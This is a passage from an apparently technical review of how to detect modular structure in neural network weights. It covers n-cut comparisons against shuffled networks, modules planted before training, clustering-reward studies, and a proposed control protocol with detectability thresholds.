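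A larger gap came from networks trained to compute 512 polynomials in two numbers, x and y. The polynomials are the sums of every possible subset of nine terms, from 1 to x²y². Each term appears in half of them, so computing it once and reusing it is efficient. After pruning, the networks averaged 8.009 and their shuffles 9.301. Pruned networks trained with an L1 penalty also scored better than all their shuffles, at 6.665 against 8.468, although the same penalty had made the MNIST networks score far worse than their shuffles. There was no comparison task without shared terms, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from reusing them.

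### Stacked images and mixed datasets

For small CNNs, Filan and colleagues put the two images in separate input channels, like the colours of a photograph, because convolution and pooling make a network less sensitive to where something appears. Each cell in the table gives the average n-cut of five networks, followed by the average for their shuffles. The number in brackets is how many of the five had a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffles.

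| Dataset | Version | Unpruned | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Same | 10.702 / 10.679 (0) | 10.347 / 9.969 (0) |
| MNIST | Diff | 10.548 / 10.583 (1) | 10.225 / 10.019 (0) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Same | 10.701 / 10.703 (0) | 10.328 / 10.109 (0) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Diff | 10.524 / 10.567 (3) | 9.953 / 9.990 (0) |

In all four comparisons, networks trained on the diff version scored as more modular than those trained on the same version, both in n-cut and relative to their shuffles. The task therefore seems to have had the expected effect, but only 4 of the 40 results were significant. The graph may not capture the whole effect because it omits the input layer, where the two images enter, so separate processing can appear only in the connections among the three hidden layers.

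Another experiment went against Filan and colleagues' initial hypothesis that modules form because different regions of a network handle different types of input. They mixed MNIST with LINES, a dataset of images labelled with the number of vertical lines they contain. If each type of image had its own region, a network trained on the mixture should have had a lower n-cut than networks trained on either dataset alone.

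The average for the mixture of MNIST and LINES fell between the averages for the two datasets alone. Without dropout, pruned networks averaged 8.880 on MNIST, 7.361 on LINES and 7.955 on the mixture. When each dataset supplied different classes (0 to 4 from LINES and 5 to 9 from MNIST), the average was 8.26. The order was the same with dropout.

The result is evidence against a complete separation but can't exclude a partial one, because the two datasets already differ by 1.5 and that difference could hide a small effect. Filan and colleagues give no shuffle scores for this experiment, so differences in the weight distributions may also have affected the n-cuts. They doubt how far the result generalizes, partly because the dropout networks trained on LINES classified only 30% of test images correctly.

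### Modules planted before training

A more direct control is to plant modules in the starting weights. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of c tags at random. They multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by a number β below 1, and the weights between neurons with the same tag by

$$1+(1-\beta)(c-1)$$

The second factor keeps the average size of the weights unchanged. The plain networks used 10 tags and β = 0.6, which gives factors of 0.6 and 4.6. About a tenth of the connections between hidden layers join neurons with the same tag, so their share of the total weight rises from 10% to 46%. The CNNs used β = 0.8, which gives factors of 0.8 and 2.8 and a share of 28%. The networks were then trained as usual, with no loss of accuracy.

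| Network and data | Pruned? | Planted | Shuffles of the planted networks | Runs below all 50 shuffles | Trained without planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, MNIST | No | 8.718 | 10.065 ± 0.031 | 5 of 5 | 10.024 |
| Plain, MNIST | Yes | 5.750 | 9.200 ± 0.038 | 5 of 5 | 8.880 |
| Plain, Fashion-MNIST | No | 8.746 | 10.022 ± 0.038 | 5 of 5 | 9.884 |
| Plain, Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 6.265 | 9.065 ± 0.035 | 5 of 5 | 8.687 |
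| Small CNN, MNIST | No | 10.528 | 10.658 ± 0.018 | 5 of 5 | 10.687 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | Yes | 10.148 | 10.001 ± 0.039 | 0 of 5 | 10.462 |
| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | No | 10.574 | 10.662 ± 0.018 | 5 of 5 | 10.643 |
| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 10.357 | 10.034 ± 0.040 | 0 of 5 | 10.377 |

The procedure passes this control for plain networks. In the pruned MNIST networks, 48% of a typical group's weight leads out of the group, compared with 77% in their shuffled versions. But the control covers only strong modules with about 26 neurons in each hidden layer. It doesn't show that the procedure would find smaller or weaker ones.

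All ten small CNNs with planted modules scored as more modular than their shuffled versions before pruning, but none did afterwards. Training and pruning may have erased the modules, in which case the test was right, or the modules may have survived and the test missed them. The published n-cuts can't show which explanation is correct because they describe the best partition the search found, not the planted one.

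Keeping the tags and measuring the share of weight inside them again after training would show whether the test had missed the modules. A share still near the original 28% would mean it had, whereas a fall to about 10% would mean the modules were gone.

Some of the planted structure probably survived in the MNIST networks. The pruned planted CNNs had an n-cut 0.31 lower than pruned CNNs trained without planting, while the shuffles of both scored almost the same (10.001 and 10.034). But the CNNs trained without planting had an n-cut 0.43 higher than their shuffles, so a reduction of 0.31 still left the planted CNNs above their own shuffles. On Fashion-MNIST, planting lowered the n-cut by only 0.02, which fits better with the planted structure having been erased. Both comparisons use averages of five networks and don't account for the spread between training runs.

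Modules were planted less strongly in the CNNs than in the plain networks, which may partly explain why the architectures' results differed. Filan and colleagues also planted modules in five VGGs, but none scored as more modular than its shuffled versions, either before or after pruning.

### Penalizing the eigenvalues

Filan and colleagues' other method rewarded clusterability throughout training. A low second eigenvalue of the matrix used in spectral clustering guarantees that the network can be divided well into two groups, and a similar result holds for more groups. They therefore added the second, third and fourth eigenvalues to the training loss, each multiplied by 0.1.

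The penalty works because each eigenvalue has a simple derivative with respect to the weights. In the six-neuron network, the second eigenvalue is 0.4. Increasing a connection between the tracks by a small amount raises this eigenvalue by 0.08 times that amount, while increasing a connection within a track lowers it by 0.02 times that amount. Training therefore weakens the connections between the tracks and strengthens those within them.

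Computing eigenvalues was slow, so Filan and colleagues tested the penalty on small networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on 7×7-pixel MNIST images. Without pruning, test accuracy stayed at about 96%. But the penalty lowered the average n-cut of the shuffled networks (to 8.14) even more than that of the networks themselves (to 8.93).

Training with the penalty provides a poor positive control, even though it did lower the n-cut. The penalty doesn't specify which neurons belong together, so there is no correct partition to compare with the search result. It also acts on a quantity closely related to the n-cut, so a lower n-cut shows that the optimization worked but gives no independent evidence of modules.

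### Separate clusters without separate functions

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, fixed the groups before training. They divided the neurons on each side of a weight matrix W into k equal groups, usually four, and rewarded the network for keeping its weight inside them. Their measure is the share of squared weight inside the groups:

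$$C=\frac{\sum_{ij}W_{ij}^2\,\delta(g_i,g_j)}{\sum_{ij}W_{ij}^2}$$

The chance level for k equal groups is 1/k. Squaring gives large weights more influence, so the tracks of the six-neuron network have a C of 32/34 = 0.94 even though they contain 80% of the absolute weight.

Golechha and colleagues first looked for clusters in ordinary models. In a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, the best two-way division had a C of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, C for four groups was 0.2403, slightly below the chance level of 0.25. After two passes of fine-tuning with the reward, C was 0.9658.

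The search method may partly explain the low scores for ordinary models. The published algorithm groups a layer's inputs and outputs in separate k-means runs, with no listed step for matching the two sets of group numbers. Without such a step, even a perfectly modular matrix could score near 1/k. Running the same search on the fine-tuned model, whose groups are known, would reveal this problem if it exists.

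Because the groups were fixed, Golechha and colleagues could also test what each one does. They switched off one group at a time to see whether the network needed it, then all but one to see whether that group was enough by itself. In the CNN trained for clusters, one group was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, but groups in the ordinary CNN also specialized in particular classes. In Gemma, a language model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, groups hardly specialized by topic in either version, and the clustered version performed worse. The GPT-2 results are hard to use because the main text and an appendix give opposite interpretations of the same counts.

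The clustered CNNs did have smaller circuits. For each CIFAR-10 class, Golechha and colleagues removed connections that didn't contribute to the result and counted the remaining parameters. Circuits in the ordinary model had 61.25% more parameters on average, which makes the clustered ones about 38% smaller. The reward can't have caused this just by removing connections between groups, because they account for only about 1% of the model's 271,424 parameters. (The paper gives 0.37%, from a count of 1,024, but a 64×64 layer with four equal groups has 3,072 connections between them.)

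A year earlier, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) reported in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* that the clusters learned disjoint, smaller circuits for the CIFAR-10 classes. The later comparison with ordinary models supports the finding that the circuits are smaller, but not the idea that clustering causes specialization.

### Known functions that the weights barely show

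Networks can also have separate functions without clearly separate weights. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) trained the recurrent networks mentioned earlier to keep the activity of two groups of neurons independent. When the task was to separate two mixed signals, the groups had a Q of 0.375 in the correlations between neurons' activity but only 0.088 in the weights. If the groups have equal strength, a Q of 0.088 means 58.8% of the weight lies inside them, compared with 50% by chance.

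Without an L2 penalty, the activity-based Q stayed at 0.380, but the weight-based Q fell to 0.013, with only 51.3% of the weight within the groups. A search over these weights would probably miss the groups. In the networks trained with the L2 penalty, a search over the activity correlations recovered the groups almost perfectly, with a normalized mutual information of 0.926. Tomoda and colleagues don't report the same search on the weights.

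On a second task, which required remembering two bits, half of the 20 networks had a weight-based Q below 0.1. Tomoda and colleagues examine one of these networks in detail. One group of its neurons had lost most of its connections and mainly carried noise, while the other group did both parts of the task. The low Q was correct for this network because it didn't contain two working modules. An analyst therefore has to confirm that the intended modules formed before counting a low Q as a failure to detect them.

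### A control protocol

To interpret a null result, the analyst needs to know which modules the procedure could have found. The following protocol measures this by planting modules in randomized copies of the network under study.

1. **Fix the procedure.** Choose the graph, weight normalization, search settings, number of groups or γ, null model and significance threshold before looking at any planted network.
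2. **Make a host without modules.** Randomize the trained network with the same null model as in the main test. The host then has the same architecture and the properties that the null model preserves.
3. **Plant the modules.** Assign neurons in every layer to modules. For a layer-wise shuffle test, swap large weights outside the modules with small ones inside until the inside share reaches the target. For a strength-preserving null, use Ansmann and Lehnertz's four-edge moves to shift weight into the modules.
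4. **Vary size and strength.** In a network with hidden layers of 256 neurons, for example, plant 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 equal modules at several strengths, with at least 20 copies of each combination. Also plant single small modules in an otherwise random network.
5. **Run the full procedure on every copy.** Include copies with nothing planted. At a threshold of 0.05, no more than about 5% of these should be significant.
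6. **Record detection and recovery separately.** Detection means a significant score. Recovery means that the groups match the planted ones, as measured by the adjusted Rand index.

Planting modules by swapping weights within layers leaves each layer's set of weights unchanged, so layer-wise shuffling gives the same distribution of networks for the planted copies as for their host. One set of 100 shuffles is therefore enough for the whole experiment. With five module sizes, five planting strengths and 20 copies of each combination, the experiment takes 600 searches instead of more than 50,000. Planting with four-edge moves preserves node strengths, so one set of randomized networks is also enough for a null model that depends only on those strengths.

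For a single planted module, the adjusted Rand index is not suitable because the rest of the network has no correct partition. The analyst can instead find the group that overlaps most with the module and divide the number of neurons they share by the number that are in at least one of them. If a group of 120 neurons contains 36 of a module's 40, the result is 36/124 = 0.29. A low value when one group contains most of the module is typical of the resolution limit.

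Theory can suggest which strengths to try. Radicchi, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Detectability threshold in weighted modular networks*, study two equal groups in a large random graph where each node has K connections on average. Suppose the connections are random and only the weights reveal the groups, with an average weight of $w_{\text{in}}$ inside them and $w_{\text{out}}$ between them. If all weights of each type are equal, a search for the highest Q using eigenvectors does better than guessing only if

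$$\frac{w_{\text{in}}-w_{\text{out}}}{w_{\text{in}}+w_{\text{out}}}>\frac{1}{\sqrt{K+1}}$$

If the weights follow exponential distributions, the right side becomes $\sqrt{2/(K+2)}$, because the variation between weights makes the groups harder to detect. The table gives these limits as shares of weight, using the average number of connections in the plain MNIST network.

| Weights kept | Connections per neuron | Inside share needed, equal weights | Inside share needed, exponential weights |
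|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 440 | 52.4% | 53.4% |
| 10% | 44 | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| 2% | 8.8 | 66% | 72% |
| 1% | 4.4 | 72% | 78% |

Modules that hold 55% of the weight would therefore be detectable before pruning but not after 90% of the weights are removed, if pruning left the surviving connections random. The formulas ignore layers and assume two equal groups, so the analyst should plant modules below, near and well above these values. Radicchi and colleagues also show that variable weights make groups harder to detect when only the placement of connections reveals them, so it is worth planting some modules by swapping zeros with non-zero weights and others by swapping only non-zero weights.

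These planted networks have random backgrounds, but a trained network may contain structure that interferes with the search. Repeating part of the experiment in the trained network would test for this. Networks whose modules formed during training, such as the reinforcement-learning policies in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, can provide a further check.

A claim that training produces no modules also needs a control in which the network has known modules before training. After training, the analyst measures the share of weight within the original modules, then runs the module search without using their labels. Comparing the two results shows whether training erased the modules or the search missed them.

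The result to report is the smallest and weakest set of modules that the procedure reliably recovers. If it recovers modules of a given size and strength in all 20 copies, the true recovery rate is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. Suppose it recovers eight equal modules when they contain 40% of the weight, but fails when there are 16 modules or when the modules contain only 30% of the weight. A null result on the trained network would then be evidence against eight modules of that strength, but the network could still contain smaller or weaker ones.
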